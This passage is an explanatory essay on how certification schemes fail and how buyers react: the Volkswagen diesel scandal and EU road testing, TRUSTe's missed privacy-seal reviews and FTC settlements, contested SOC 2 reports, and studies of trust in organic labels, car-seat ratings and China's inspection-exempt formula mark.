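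When eight countries retested diesel cars, they found a problem well beyond Volkswagen. Almost all recent models exceeded the NOx limit on the road, sometimes by more than ten times. Some of the excess was legal, because the old European test cycle was gentle and makers could exploit details such as tyre pressure and the weight of the test car. Drivers who relied on an approval were misled whether or not the maker had broken the law. Volkswagen was to blame for its fraud, but the rules caused much of the wider gap between test results and emissions on the road.

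### American buyers blamed other German carmakers

Car buyers could avoid a brand, but they had no easy way to punish a type-approval authority. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the scandal hurt BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, the German makers in the United States that did not belong to the Volkswagen group.

They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period:

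effect = (German makers after − German makers before) − (other makers after − other makers before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a change in the economy. The researchers combined it with demand estimation, which infers the dollar value buyers place on a feature from their choices among cars at different prices. This let them express the lost reputation in dollars.

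Compared with what would have happened without the scandal, the average value that buyers placed on these makers' vehicles fell by $2,057, and the makers' annual sales fell by 34.6%. The actual changes from one year to the next may differ. The drop in sales seems large beside the drop in value, which is about 4% of the price of an illustrative $50,000 car. Buyers would have to switch brands very readily for a loss of that size to cut a maker's sales by a third, so the 34.6% probably depends more on the details of the model than the $2,057 does.

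The method can also mistake the effect of something else that hurt German brands in late 2015 for an effect of the scandal, so Bachmann and colleagues examined internet searches and Twitter sentiment about the makers as well. Both supported the interpretation that the loss came from damage to reputation. The result fits the idea that makers can share a reputation, in this case through their nationality and without anyone having set up a scheme.

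A maker's nationality was a poor guide to whether its cars had problems. By September 2018, EU figures on NOx recalls listed 1.3 million vehicles from Renault-Nissan, 1.1 million from Daimler, which makes Mercedes-Benz, and 4,406 from BMW. These are European recalls, and a recall doesn't prove cheating, but an American who avoided BMW and bought a Nissan instead did not clearly have good grounds for that choice. There was still some reason to suspect the German makers, since in 2018 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on emissions technology.

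The study does not measure trust in the approval, and its design would hide a general loss of trust. If the scandal had made Americans doubt every EPA certificate and had taken $500 off the value of every car, German and other makers' cars would have lost the same amount, and the difference between them would not have changed. Buyers also could not show their distrust by choosing an unapproved car, because no dealer could legally sell them one.

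City governments also rely on approvals, and some continued to do so after the scandal. Many European cities use the Euro standards, the emission classes numbered from 1 to 6 that cars meet at type approval, to decide which cars may enter low-emission zones. The scandal made several countries more willing to restrict traffic. But the European Court of Auditors warned that the classes were not a reliable indicator of NOx on the road, and found at least four zones that relied on the class alone, without even distinguishing diesel from petrol.

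### Testing on the road

The most important change was a test that is much harder for a car to detect. In the Real Driving Emissions test, a car carrying portable instruments drives in traffic on public roads, through urban, rural and motorway sections. Its average NOx emissions must stay below a limit both for the whole trip and for the urban part. A working group had chosen this approach in October 2012, and a committee of member states approved it on 28 October 2015, less than six weeks after the EPA's accusation.

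The new test was more realistic, but its limits were looser than the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car. The Commission first proposed a temporary road limit of 128, but the final rules allowed 168 until the end of 2020. The limit then fell to 114.4, and the remaining margin was meant to cover the lower accuracy of portable instruments.

The road test also does not cover temperatures below −7 °C or aggressive driving, so a maker could still tune a car to run cleanly only in the conditions the test covers. Cars must still pass a laboratory test, which now has a longer and faster cycle. Since May 2016 makers have had to declare every strategy that changes how the emission controls work, which brings Europe close to the American rule that Volkswagen evaded. Road tests make these declarations more useful, because a tester who finds unexplained emissions can check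 whether the maker declared the cause.

### New powers over makers and authorities

In May 2018 the EU adopted a regulation that gave the Commission powers it had lacked during the scandal. It can now test and inspect cars itself, order recalls, and suspend or withdraw approvals granted by national authorities. The Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* puts the maximum fine at €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle. Technical services that falsify test results can also face penalties, according to a European Parliament summary. The rules applied from 1 September 2020, according to Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect* (2020).

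The maximum fine for the 8.2 million cars that the Volkswagen group recalled in the EU would be about €247 billion. No regulator would impose that much, because the fine must also be proportionate. The European Commission may fine a manufacturer only if no member state has already done so for the same breach, and in early 2022 it was still consulting on how to calculate the amounts.

The rules require few checks. Each country must test one vehicle for every 40,000 registered, with a minimum of five, and at least a fifth of those tests must cover exhaust emissions. The auditors calculated that this comes to three cars a year for the Netherlands. Approval authorities must also retest some models in use, about five each for France, Spain and Luxembourg. The Commission's research centre planned to test another 40 to 50 models a year.

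Recognised outside groups may now run official tests too, which is important because outsiders exposed Volkswagen's cheating. The equipment costs about €80,000, not including staff or vehicle hire. The auditors noted that cheaper roadside sensors are less accurate but usually good enough to identify the most polluting cars for proper testing.

### Did the cars get cleaner?

New diesel cars emitted considerably less NOx on the road. Cars approved under the Euro 5 standard had averaged around 800 milligrams per kilometre, and the first Euro 6 cars around 450. By November 2018, 463 diesel models from 28 brands had passed the road test, which meant emitting no more than 168 milligrams per kilometre. These approval results deserve more confidence than the earlier, misleading ones, because a car on a public road cannot easily detect that it is being tested.

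Repairs to cars already sold went less well in Europe than in the US. Most European recalls only updated the software. Motoring clubs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland tested nine updated cars on a simulated motorway drive and found that NOx had fallen by 25% on average, to about 590 milligrams per kilometre, more than three times the Euro 5 limit. Nine cars are too few to be conclusive, but the auditors could find very few other published results. In the US, Volkswagen had to bring the cars below the limit set for them or take them off the road, and the EPA checked each proposed fix. In September 2017 the EPA rejected the fix for Passats with manual gearboxes.

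### Who paid, and who lost an approval

The United States punished Volkswagen much more heavily than Europe did. The company pleaded guilty to three criminal charges, paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and agreed to spend billions more on reducing pollution and building charging stations for electric cars. By early 2019, no EU member state had fined any maker for breaking the type-approval rules. Volkswagen did pay €1 billion to the German state of Lower Saxony for failures of supervision and unfair economic advantage, and the Dutch consumer authority fined it €450,000, the most that national law allowed. No European authority had withdrawn a type approval by March 2017, when the European Parliament's inquiry reported.

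Courts later gave buyers and campaigners more power. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Volkswagen liable to a man who had bought one of the cars. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that environmental associations must be able to challenge a type approval in court if the car may contain an illegal defeat device. That case concerned a software update for Volkswagen cars that the German approval authority had accepted as a repair. In March 2023 the same court held that the type-approval rules also protect individual buyers, so a buyer who suffers damage from an illegal device can claim compensation from the maker. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

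Japan acted faster against Daihatsu, a subsidiary of Toyota that makes small cars. In December 2023 an independent committee reported 174 irregularities in the company's certification tests, across 64 models. In some crash tests, for example, engineers had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's own sensor. Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models, and in January 2024 the transport ministry withdrew type approval from three small trucks, including versions sold under the Toyota and Mazda names. The ministry then retested the other models and let each one ship again once it passed. Daihatsu had mostly faked tests that its cars could pass, whereas Volkswagen's cars had passed a test that did not reflect how they ran on the road.

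## What happened to online privacy seals when the checks turned out not to have been done?

Privacy seals are voluntary, unlike the type approval that new cars need before they can be sold in Europe. Websites apply and pay for them, usually to reassure visitors about to enter an email address or a card number. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, an American organisation that began certifying websites in 1997 and promised to review every certified company each year. Between 2006 and 2013 it skipped more than 1,000 of those reviews.

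### What a site did to get the seal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices, later took action against TRUSTe, and its *Complaint* describes how the seal worked. An applicant had to meet TRUSTe's requirements on openness about personal data and the choices its site gave visitors. TRUSTe checked by scanning the site, interviewing the client, collecting documents and testing pages by hand. The client then displayed the seal on its privacy policy page. Clicking the seal opened a page on TRUSTe's website showing the holder's name and the seal's validity date, so a copied seal was easy to detect.

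TRUSTe (2007) told the public that a site with the seal "keeps its promises to protect your privacy" and gives people a choice about how it uses their information. This was a modest assurance, because a site could easily keep its promises by promising little. TRUSTe also relied on what applicants told it. In Thompson Coburn's *Certifying privacy compliance* (2014), a lawyer says clients "self-certified" that they followed TRUSTe's rules and their own privacy policies.

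### Were certified sites safer?

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without privacy seals among about half a million of the web's most popular sites. He identified seal holders from the published member lists of TRUSTe and a rival, the Better Business Bureau's BBBOnLine privacy seal. He judged the sites by the ratings of SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems looked for behaviour that visitors cannot easily see. One system gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. Another installed each program a site offered on its own virtual computer and scanned that computer for spyware.

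| Group of sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's members were more than twice as likely as other sites to be untrustworthy by this measure. Of the 924 members, 50 failed, compared with about 23 if they had failed at the rate for uncertified sites. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. BBBOnLine's members did better than average, but only three failed, so the difference could be luck.

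Edelman used Bayes' rule to work out when a seal is good news. It should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

One researcher found the TRUSTe seal on about 0.17% of trustworthy popular sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a site with the seal was less likely to be trustworthy. A visitor who knew his figures would have been 97.5% confident in a popular site before seeing the seal and 94.6% confident afterwards.

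Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which a weakly policed mark tends to attract the applicants who most need to look trustworthy. A famous shop gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, while a site that offers "free" gifts in return for personal details gains much more. A careful certifier would reject such a site, but a lenient one sells it the same seal it sells to everyone else.

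TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal and earned no such fee from a site it refused. By Edelman's count, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none of them required a member to change its practices.

### Could something else explain the result?

Differences between the sites that apply for a privacy seal and those that don't could explain part of the gap. A site that collects email addresses has a reason to want a seal and can also send junk mail, while a plain page of text has little use for a seal and hardly any way to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. Converted into probabilities, his estimates imply that roughly 7% of TRUSTe's members in this group were untrustworthy, against 5% of the others, which lowers the ratio from more than two to about one and a half.

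This control is rough, because it groups a newspaper that has an email newsletter with a firm whose business is collecting addresses. A finer comparison might have narrowed the gap further. But the seal was supposed to help visitors tell good data-collecting sites from bad ones, and Edelman's figures give no evidence that TRUSTe's did. The evidence for BBBOnLine is less clear than his text suggests, because his table contradicts it with a negative estimate among complex sites, which may be a misprint.

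The data also cannot distinguish adverse selection from bad behaviour that began after certification. Some sites may have applied in good faith and become careless once they had the seal. Stricter entry checks would not have caught them, though regular follow-up checks might have.

TRUSTe (2006) objected to the study's use of SiteAdvisor ratings, arguing that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The two organisations also applied different standards. For example, SiteAdvisor marked a site down for sending too many emails, while TRUSTe set no such limit. The study therefore measures behaviour that most visitors would object to, whether or not TRUSTe's rules allowed it, rather than how many members broke those rules.

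TRUSTe replied to Edelman that it rejected 12% of applicants and made every successful one change something first. But it wrote that, as an accreditation scheme, it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". Edelman had named four untrustworthy members. TRUSTe answered that two had left the programme, a third was on its customer list only because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. Carolyn Hodge, replying for the company, acknowledged that some firms were no longer members because Edelman had pointed them out.

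TRUSTe also explained in its reply that its website rules did not cover some problems with software. In a comment below, a reader complained that the company had cleared Microsoft and RealNetworks on such grounds years earlier, and asked where on its website it explained this limit to the public.

Edelman's theory also predicts that a seal's members become less trustworthy over time. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies that wanted to avoid regulation, and their reputation attracted less reputable firms to the seal. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. The 2006 figure covers TRUSTe's whole membership, apparently including sites too obscure for the main comparison. The trend is weaker evidence than the main comparison because Edelman had only recent ratings and had to assume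 that sites had always behaved the same way. Sites that had closed could no longer fail a test, which may make the early members look more trustworthy than they were.

The seal kept spreading after the study. Edelman counted 1,554 certified sites in January 2006, and by June 2007 TRUSTe claimed more than 2,400, including Apple, eBay and Facebook.

### The reviews that nobody did

A site can rewrite its privacy policy or add tracking software at any time, so a check made last year may be out of date. TRUSTe's annual review was meant to catch such changes, along with new owners and new business models. In November 2014 the FTC announced that TRUSTe had failed to carry out this review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013, even though it stated on its website that certified companies were reviewed every year.

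TRUSTe (2014) replied that it had missed less than 10% of the reviews due in that period, all for clients on multi-year agreements, and that it had since fixed the process. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy seal programme* (2014), TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, added that over 90% of these clients had signed two-year contracts, so the company had reviewed most of them every other year.

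If both sides' figures are right, more than 10,000 reviews were due, and TRUSTe did most of them. But the missed reviews were for clients on two-year contracts, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often TRUSTe reviewed those clients. Visitors could not see which sites had such contracts. The FTC did not allege that any particular unreviewed site had misused data, so nobody knows how much harm the missed reviews caused.

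The FTC's other charge concerned TRUSTe's status. TRUSTe was a non-profit organisation until July 2008 and required clients to say so in their privacy policies. It then became a for-profit company, but some clients' policies still called it a non-profit in the autumn of 2013. The commissioners disagreed about who was to blame (Federal Register, 2014). Maureen Ohlhausen, who dissented on this charge, pointed out that TRUSTe had announced the change and asked clients to update their policies. Three of her colleagues replied that TRUSTe had kept recertifying policies that contained a false statement about itself, when it could have refused.

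The FTC's final *Decision and Order*, issued in March 2015, required TRUSTe to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order bars the company from misrepresenting its checks, how often it makes them, or its corporate status until at least 2035. TRUSTe also had to give the FTC sworn annual reports for ten years on how it vetted members of its children's privacy scheme. The order did not require TRUSTe to review ordinary websites every year, so the company could have complied by dropping its promise to do so.

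The Center for Digital Democracy's *Consumer, Children’s, and Privacy Groups Challenge Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Settlement* called the settlement's terms too lenient and said that years of deception had harmed parents in particular.

### How a seal protected Hasbro

The children's scheme soon caused TRUSTe more trouble. US law requires websites aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information, and since 2013 this has effectively covered tracking by outside companies. The FTC approves private schemes, known as safe harbors, that certify compliance with these rules. A certified company counts as complying, so the seal has legal value even if no parent notices it.

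In September 2016, New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, concluded after a two-year investigation that Hasbro, Mattel, Viacom and JumpStart Games had broken the law. Addady (2016) reports that outside firms had tracked young visitors to the companies' sites. Mattel, Viacom and JumpStart paid a total of $835,000. Hasbro, which belonged to TRUSTe's scheme, paid no fine, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*.

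Schneiderman then turned to the certifier. TRUSTe scanned its clients' sites for tracking software, but according to InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017), he alleged that it left out most or all of the children's pages. It also failed to give clients the relevant results, and it accepted their word that the trackers it found were legal. According to Hunton (2017), the scheme had 32 customers, and TRUSTe had certified sites despite information that their trackers collected children's data unlawfully. Roblox, the games platform, was another client whose site allowed outside firms to track children.

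In April 2017 TRUSTe agreed to pay $100,000, review each member of its children's scheme every year, and train the staff who assess them. Babel replied that the investigation covered a period before the FTC's order became final, and that TRUSTe had already introduced most of the measures. The timing supports his first point, but it also means that both cases concern the same period of poor checking. The seal had still spared Hasbro a fine, and TRUSTe paid much less than the average uncertified company in the same investigation.

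### What became of the seals

TRUSTe renamed itself TrustArc but kept the old name on its seal. Brand Zoo, the agency that created the new name, explained that technology services had become the larger part of the business, while most people still thought of TRUSTe as a privacy certifier. The company may also have wanted some distance from the scandals, but that can't have been the whole reason, because TrustArc's *TRUSTe Privacy Certification and Assurance Services* still offers clients a "TRUSTe Verified Privacy" seal, which TrustArc hosts and links to a validation page.

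The evidence that large clients left is weak. IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program* reports that Hasbro and Roblox had stopped using the children's scheme by the time of the settlement. Two departures are too few to show a trend, and either company may have left for other reasons.

BBBOnLine, which checked applicants more thoroughly, fared worse. It required members to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Applications took a long time and a backlog built up. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote. Soon after he finished a draft, it closed the programme to new applicants, which he attributes to the small number of sites that had joined. The Bureau checked the roughly 50,000 members of its separate reliability seal less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy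 than the members of the privacy programme. Few sites were willing to go through a slow, expensive check when visitors could not tell the two kinds of seal apart.

The FTC first removed a children's privacy scheme from its approved list in 2021, two decades after the rules took effect. The scheme was run by Aristotle, a company known mainly for supplying data to political campaigns. According to the FTC, its staff warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members properly, received an inadequate answer, and said they would recommend withdrawing its approval. Aristotle pulled out on 1 June. MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program* reported that Aristotle's chief executive, John Phillips, denied any intentional breach of the rules and said only "two or three small clients" had used the service in recent years.

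Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, criticised the whole arrangement, saying there was "a clear conflict of interest" when websites fund the bodies that police them. TRUSTe had the same conflict and a much larger failure on record, but it was still one of six approved schemes in 2025, according to Mondaq.

In 2025 the FTC made the schemes easier to monitor by changing what they must assess, disclose and report (*Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, 2025). Each scheme had to publish a list of its members within 90 days of the rule's publication and send the FTC fuller reports within six months, according to Skadden's *FTC Finalizes Long-Awaited Child Online Privacy Rule Amendments* (2025). Schemes must also update the list every six months and explain every three years how they assess members, including the technology they use (FTC, *COPPA Final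 Rule*, 2025).

The member lists may matter most. Edelman could compare certified and uncertified sites only because TRUSTe and BBBOnLine published their lists. Anyone can now make the same comparison for children's sites and use successive lists to see which companies leave after a scandal. But the companies still pay the schemes that certify them.

### Security reports from a template?

A similar accusation arose in 2026 over security reports, which business customers often demand before handing over data. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor assesses a firm's controls for protecting information. A certificate for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, is a management-system certificate. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that automates preparation for both.

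DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company Delve of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that auditors merely signed off. The accusers are anonymous and describe themselves as former customers. Corporate Compliance Insights reports their claim that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. Delve denied fabricating reports, and its chief executive called the allegations misleading (DevelopmentCorporate, *The Delve Whistleblower Files*, 2026).

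The allegations remain unproven, and matching text would not settle them, because auditors can reasonably reuse a template for similar clients. The main question is whether anybody tested each client's controls. If the accusers are right, Delve's customers may be worse off than Hasbro was. Hasbro's seal protected it from a fine despite the poor checks behind it, but IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed security certificate may be liable for it.

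## Do buyers stop trusting a mark after bad news about it?

More websites bought the TRUSTe seal after Edelman showed that it attracted untrustworthy sites, but nobody measured whether their visitors trusted it less. Researchers have measured buyers' reactions to bad news about chocolate, organic food, car seats and infant formula. Some asked people what they thought of a mark, and others recorded what people bought or paid. The results can differ because people can easily say that a label has become less credible, while avoiding the products that carry it may mean paying more or breaking a habit.

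### What people say: chocolate and organic food

Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation, tests products and grades them in its magazine, *test*. The grades also serve as a quality label. In late November 2013 it failed a hazelnut chocolate made by Ritter Sport. Hildenbrand and Kühl (2014), in *Ritter Sport und Stiftung Warentest*, explain that the chocolate failed for misleading labelling, not low quality. The testers believed the company had described an artificial flavouring as natural. A Munich court granted Ritter Sport an injunction on 28 November 2013 and confirmed it the following January, according to Gleiss Lutz, which represented the company. Stiftung Warentest appealed and lost.

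Researchers used the affair as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside their control that changes what people know. In a questionnaire, they showed people three real newspaper headlines, two about the defeat in court and one about pressure on Stiftung Warentest over controversial tests, and then asked how credible they found the label. They concluded that the negative headlines had undermined its credibility. This is plausible, but people who have just read that a tester lost in court will probably rate its label lower whether or not the news changes what they buy.

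A randomised trial by Müller and Gaus (2015), *Consumer Response to Negative Media Information About Certified Organic Food Products*, gives firmer evidence. One group watched a documentary with examples of fraud in organic food and of shoppers misunderstanding the labels. Compared with the control group, they trusted organic labels less, thought less well of organic food and were less inclined to buy it. These differences remained two weeks later, but the group did not report buying significantly less organic food.

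Two weeks may be too short for shopping habits to change, and people remember their purchases badly, which makes a small change hard to detect. Some participants may also have kept buying organic food because they knew no better way to avoid pesticides. We can't tell from the trial which of these explanations is right. We also can't tell whether fraud alone would have lowered trust, since the documentary covered misunderstandings as well as fraud. Almost all of the effect on intentions came through people's attitudes to organic food, so the documentary seems to have harmed the product's image as well as the label's.

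Stated trust can also recover, although the evidence is weak. The organic trade fair BIOFACH (2025) reports that around half of respondents in 2019 regarded "organic" as a marketing ploy, and that consumers now put the chance that an organic product is genuine at about 60% on average. BIOFACH calls this a distinct increase in trust, but the two figures come from different questions, and a trade fair has an interest in reporting good news. It also reports that people who doubt the controls are rarely willing to pay more for organic food, which suggests that distrust should eventually reduce sales.

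### What people buy: organic milk

Kiesel (2012), in *A Definition at Last, But What Does it All Mean*, used supermarket scanner data, which don't rely on shoppers' memories, to see how newspaper articles about organic food affected sales of organic milk in 181 Californian stores. The main analysis covers the first 41 weeks of 2002, before national organic rules and the government's organic seal came into force, so it measures reactions to news about organic food in general rather than about an established seal.

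Like the study of German carmakers after the Volkswagen scandal, Kiesel's used difference-in-differences. It compared weeks with and without news coverage by how well organic milk sold relative to conventional milk in the same store:

relative sales = log(organic half-gallons sold) − log(conventional half-gallons sold)

Kiesel found that relative sales rose by about 5% in weeks with news coverage, after adjusting for the price difference between the two kinds of milk and a general upward trend. The change varied with the type of article. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from Kiesel's standard errors.

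| Newspaper coverage that week | Estimated change in relative sales of organic milk | Range |
|---|---|---|
| National, about organic milk | +10.7% | +6.6% to +14.8% |
| National, about organic food generally | +4.5% | +1.6% to +7.4% |
| Local, supportive | +7.0% | +3.9% to +10.1% |
| National, critical | −0.2% | −4.5% to +4.1% |
| Local, critical | −4.6% | −12.0% to +2.8% |

Critical articles had no statistically significant effect on sales, but the estimate for critical local coverage is too uncertain to rule out a loss of more than a tenth. Sales gains from news coverage did not last. Relative sales fell by 4.8% the following week, perhaps because shoppers still had milk in the fridge.

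Gayle, Wang and Fang (2022), in *The Organic Food Price Premium and its Susceptibility to News Media Coverage*, found that bad news does reduce what shoppers will pay. They used sales from 187 stores in Illinois, Michigan and Wisconsin between 2006 and 2012. On average, shoppers would pay $1.19 a gallon extra for organic milk, about 19% of its price. The researchers then asked 144 people to read newspaper articles published from 2009 onwards and judge whether each would make them more or less likely to buy organic milk. They related the extra amount shoppers would pay, or premium, to the monthly number of articles of each kind:

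premium this month = a + b × premium last month + c × log(favourable articles) + d × log(unfavourable articles) + e × log(neutral articles)

Unfavourable articles lowered the premium by more than favourable ones raised it, and neutral articles also raised it. The model includes the previous month's premium so that opinions can persist from one month to the next. The estimates use four years of monthly data, which gives at most 48 observations.

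These results are compatible with Kiesel's. Weekly carton sales from one chain could easily fail to show a modest fall in what people are willing to pay, particularly as critical articles were rare. Neither study isolates the effect of news about a certifier's failure, since an unfavourable article could cover anything that puts people off organic milk. Gayle and colleagues mention a 2017 Washington Post report that cows at a large organic dairy in Colorado were not grazing as the rules required. That story would have been a better test, but their sales data end in 2012.

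### Buyers who never looked at the label

Bad news about a mark can only change the behaviour of buyers who used it to choose products. Houde (2014), in *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information*, studied American refrigerator buyers and Energy Star, a voluntary label for energy-efficient appliances. Some buyers would pay far more for the label than the electricity it saved them was worth. Others considered electricity costs but not the label, and some seemed to ignore both.

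Averages across all buyers hide these differences. Suppose 30% of buyers follow a label and a scandal drives away half of them. Only 15% of purchases change, and researchers looking at total sales could easily conclude that the reaction was mild. Houde did not study a scandal, so nobody knows whether the label's most devoted followers would be the first or the last to leave. They could have replaced the label fairly easily, because anyone could look up the electricity costs it summarised.

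### A false alarm about car seats

The American magazine Consumer Reports rates products rather than certifying them, but parents use its ratings much as they would use a mark. In January 2007 it told readers that only two of the 12 infant car seats it had tested were worth buying. Two weeks later it withdrew the report. Its side-impact tests had been run at nearly 70 mph, not the 38 mph the magazine had stated (Claims Journal 2007). Consumer Reports had wanted to go beyond the usual test, which covered only frontal crashes at 30 mph. The road-safety agency NHTSA bought 11 of the 12 seats, tested them as the magazine had described, and got very different results (KPBS 2007).

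In laboratory experiments, people who receive false feedback tend to keep acting on it after the experimenter corrects it, which suggests that people can't ignore information they know is wrong. *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports* (2011), by Wharton professor Uri Simonsohn, tested this using 5,471 online auctions of car seats that ended before, during and after the two weeks in which the ratings stood.

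Six of the seats had also appeared in the magazine's 2005 ratings, so Simonsohn could see how far each had moved. A seat's average auction price rose or fell by about 3% for every place it gained or lost, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine. A typical move of four places changed the price by about 12%. Because the error had made the new ratings essentially random, the price changes must have come from the ratings and not from what parents already knew about the seats.

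After the retraction, prices returned almost immediately to their earlier level, except for a seat made by Evenflo that had also failed the standard 30 mph test. Its price stayed down. So buyers disregarded only the part of the article that was wrong, rather than forgetting all of it.

Publicity probably helped, since local newspapers ran 118 stories about the retraction and only 51 about the original ratings. Parents also read safety news more carefully than most shoppers read most news.

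The auctions measured buyers' opinion of the seats, so they are only indirect evidence of trust in Consumer Reports. If anything, the quick reversal suggests that buyers still believed the magazine, because they acted on its retraction, although NHTSA's tests may have persuaded some of them. The error had also made good seats look bad, so parents lost little by learning that their seat was safer than they had thought. Buyers have much more reason to be angry when a certifier has to announce that a seat it passed is dangerous.

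### China's inspection-exempt mark

In September 2008, investigators found that Chinese companies had sold infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes milk appear to contain more protein than it does. The formula killed six infants and made more than 300,000 ill, according to Caixin Global's *Infant-Formula Makers Milk Chinese Consumers’ Wallets* (2017). Some of the companies had a government mark that exempted them from inspection.

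Jin, Lin and Yao (2011), in *Do Consumers Trust the National Inspection Exemption Brands*, describe how the mark worked. A firm qualified if its products had passed state or provincial inspections for three consecutive years and their quality was stable. No government agency at any level would inspect those products for the next three years. The firm had to report on their quality once a year and could use the mark on its packaging and in advertisements.

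The scheme, launched in 2000, was meant to exempt reliable firms from repeated inspections and show shoppers which firms were reliable. City and provincial inspectors often repeated one another's tests on goods from elsewhere, which kept new competitors out of local markets. Shoppers had reason to want the information, since in 2001 the national inspection agency had found nearly 40% of the foods it tested substandard. By the start of 2008, 4,232 firms in 290 industries held the title. But the scheme ended follow-up checks on firms with good records, so a titled firm that began to cheat was less likely to get caught than an untitled one.

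The mark seems to have increased companies' revenue. Jin and colleagues analysed 1,189 Chinese dairy companies between 1998 and 2007. Their estimates imply that revenue per employee rose by about 60% more in a firm's first year with the mark than in firms without it, though the margin of error runs from about 6% to nearly 150%. When the analysis allows for characteristics such as a firm's age and ownership, the estimated advantage is between 28% and 55%. Firms that were about to grow anyway may have been more likely to seek the mark, so the true effect is probably smaller.

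### Why the exemption made cheating more attractive

Jin and colleagues also present a theoretical model in which the title benefits shoppers. In the model, buyers learn a product's quality only after using it, and at first they assume that an unknown firm sells the worst quality they would accept. A good newcomer therefore has to sell its first batch at a loss, and later recovers the loss through a slightly higher price:

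price = cost of the firm's quality + r × (cost of the firm's quality − cost of the worst acceptable quality)

Here r is the interest rate for one period. A titled firm starts with a better reputation, because buyers assume that it meets the legal standard. Its initial loss is smaller, and so is the extra it needs to charge:

price = cost of the firm's quality + r × (cost of the firm's quality − cost of the legal standard)

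Suppose, using invented numbers, that formula of exactly legal quality costs 50 yuan to make, the worst acceptable formula costs 30, and interest is 10%. Without the title, the price is 50 yuan plus 10% of the 20-yuan difference, or 52 yuan. With the title it is 50 yuan, so shoppers save 2 yuan.

Those 2 yuan also kept the firm honest. At 10% interest, earning 2 yuan per period from its good name gives the firm future earnings worth 20 yuan, exactly what it could save by selling one batch of the worst formula. At a price of 50 yuan, the firm earns nothing by staying honest but still saves 20 yuan by cheating. The lower price is therefore safe only if somebody stops titled firms from falling below the legal standard, and inspectors had promised to stay away. Jin and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formulas.

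The melamine problem was worse than the one in the model, because parents could not detect melamine even after feeding the formula to a child. A firm that cheated therefore did not lose its reputation after one batch.

### What the mark was worth after the scandal

Sanlu, then China's fourth-largest dairy company, recalled its formula on 11 September 2008. Five days later, the national inspection agency's tests found melamine in the milk powder of 22 out of 109 companies. Eight of the 22, more than a third, held a valid exemption, compared with about a fifth of the dairy firms in Jin and colleagues' data in 2007. This suggests that the mark was no protection against melamine, but the comparison is rough. Exempt firms were more likely than others to specialise in milk powder, and a fair comparison would need the number of exempt firms among the 109.

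In the first ten days of October 2008, less than a month after the recall, Jin and colleagues interviewed 1,228 mothers of infants and young children in Shenyang, a large city in the north-east. The interviewers told each mother that inspectors had found melamine in liquid milk from some titled companies. They also asked which brand of formula she was buying. The researchers then estimated how each brand's price and title affected the mothers' choices.

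Mothers still preferred titled brands. Their choices imply they would pay about 9 yuan more per kilogram for formula with the title, when milk powder cost 75 yuan per kilogram on average. The preference was stronger among college-educated mothers, particularly those who bought Chinese brands.

This surprising finding needs some caution. The estimate is imprecise enough that its 95% range just includes no preference. Titled firms were also much more likely to own one of the ten leading brands, so mothers may partly have been choosing familiar names, although the researchers tried to allow for differences between brands. Most importantly, the researchers had no survey from before the scandal. The mothers' preference may have been far stronger in August, so the results can't show how much trust the mark had lost.

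The government soon abolished the mark for food. Jin and colleagues questioned the decision and suggested keeping the mark, with random inspections and heavy penalties. Their survey suggests that some mothers still found the mark useful, but it isn't evidence that the mark was accurate. With no other guide to domestic formula, a mother could reasonably prefer a firm that had once passed three years of inspections to one that might never have passed any.

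### Exporters that inspectors had cleared

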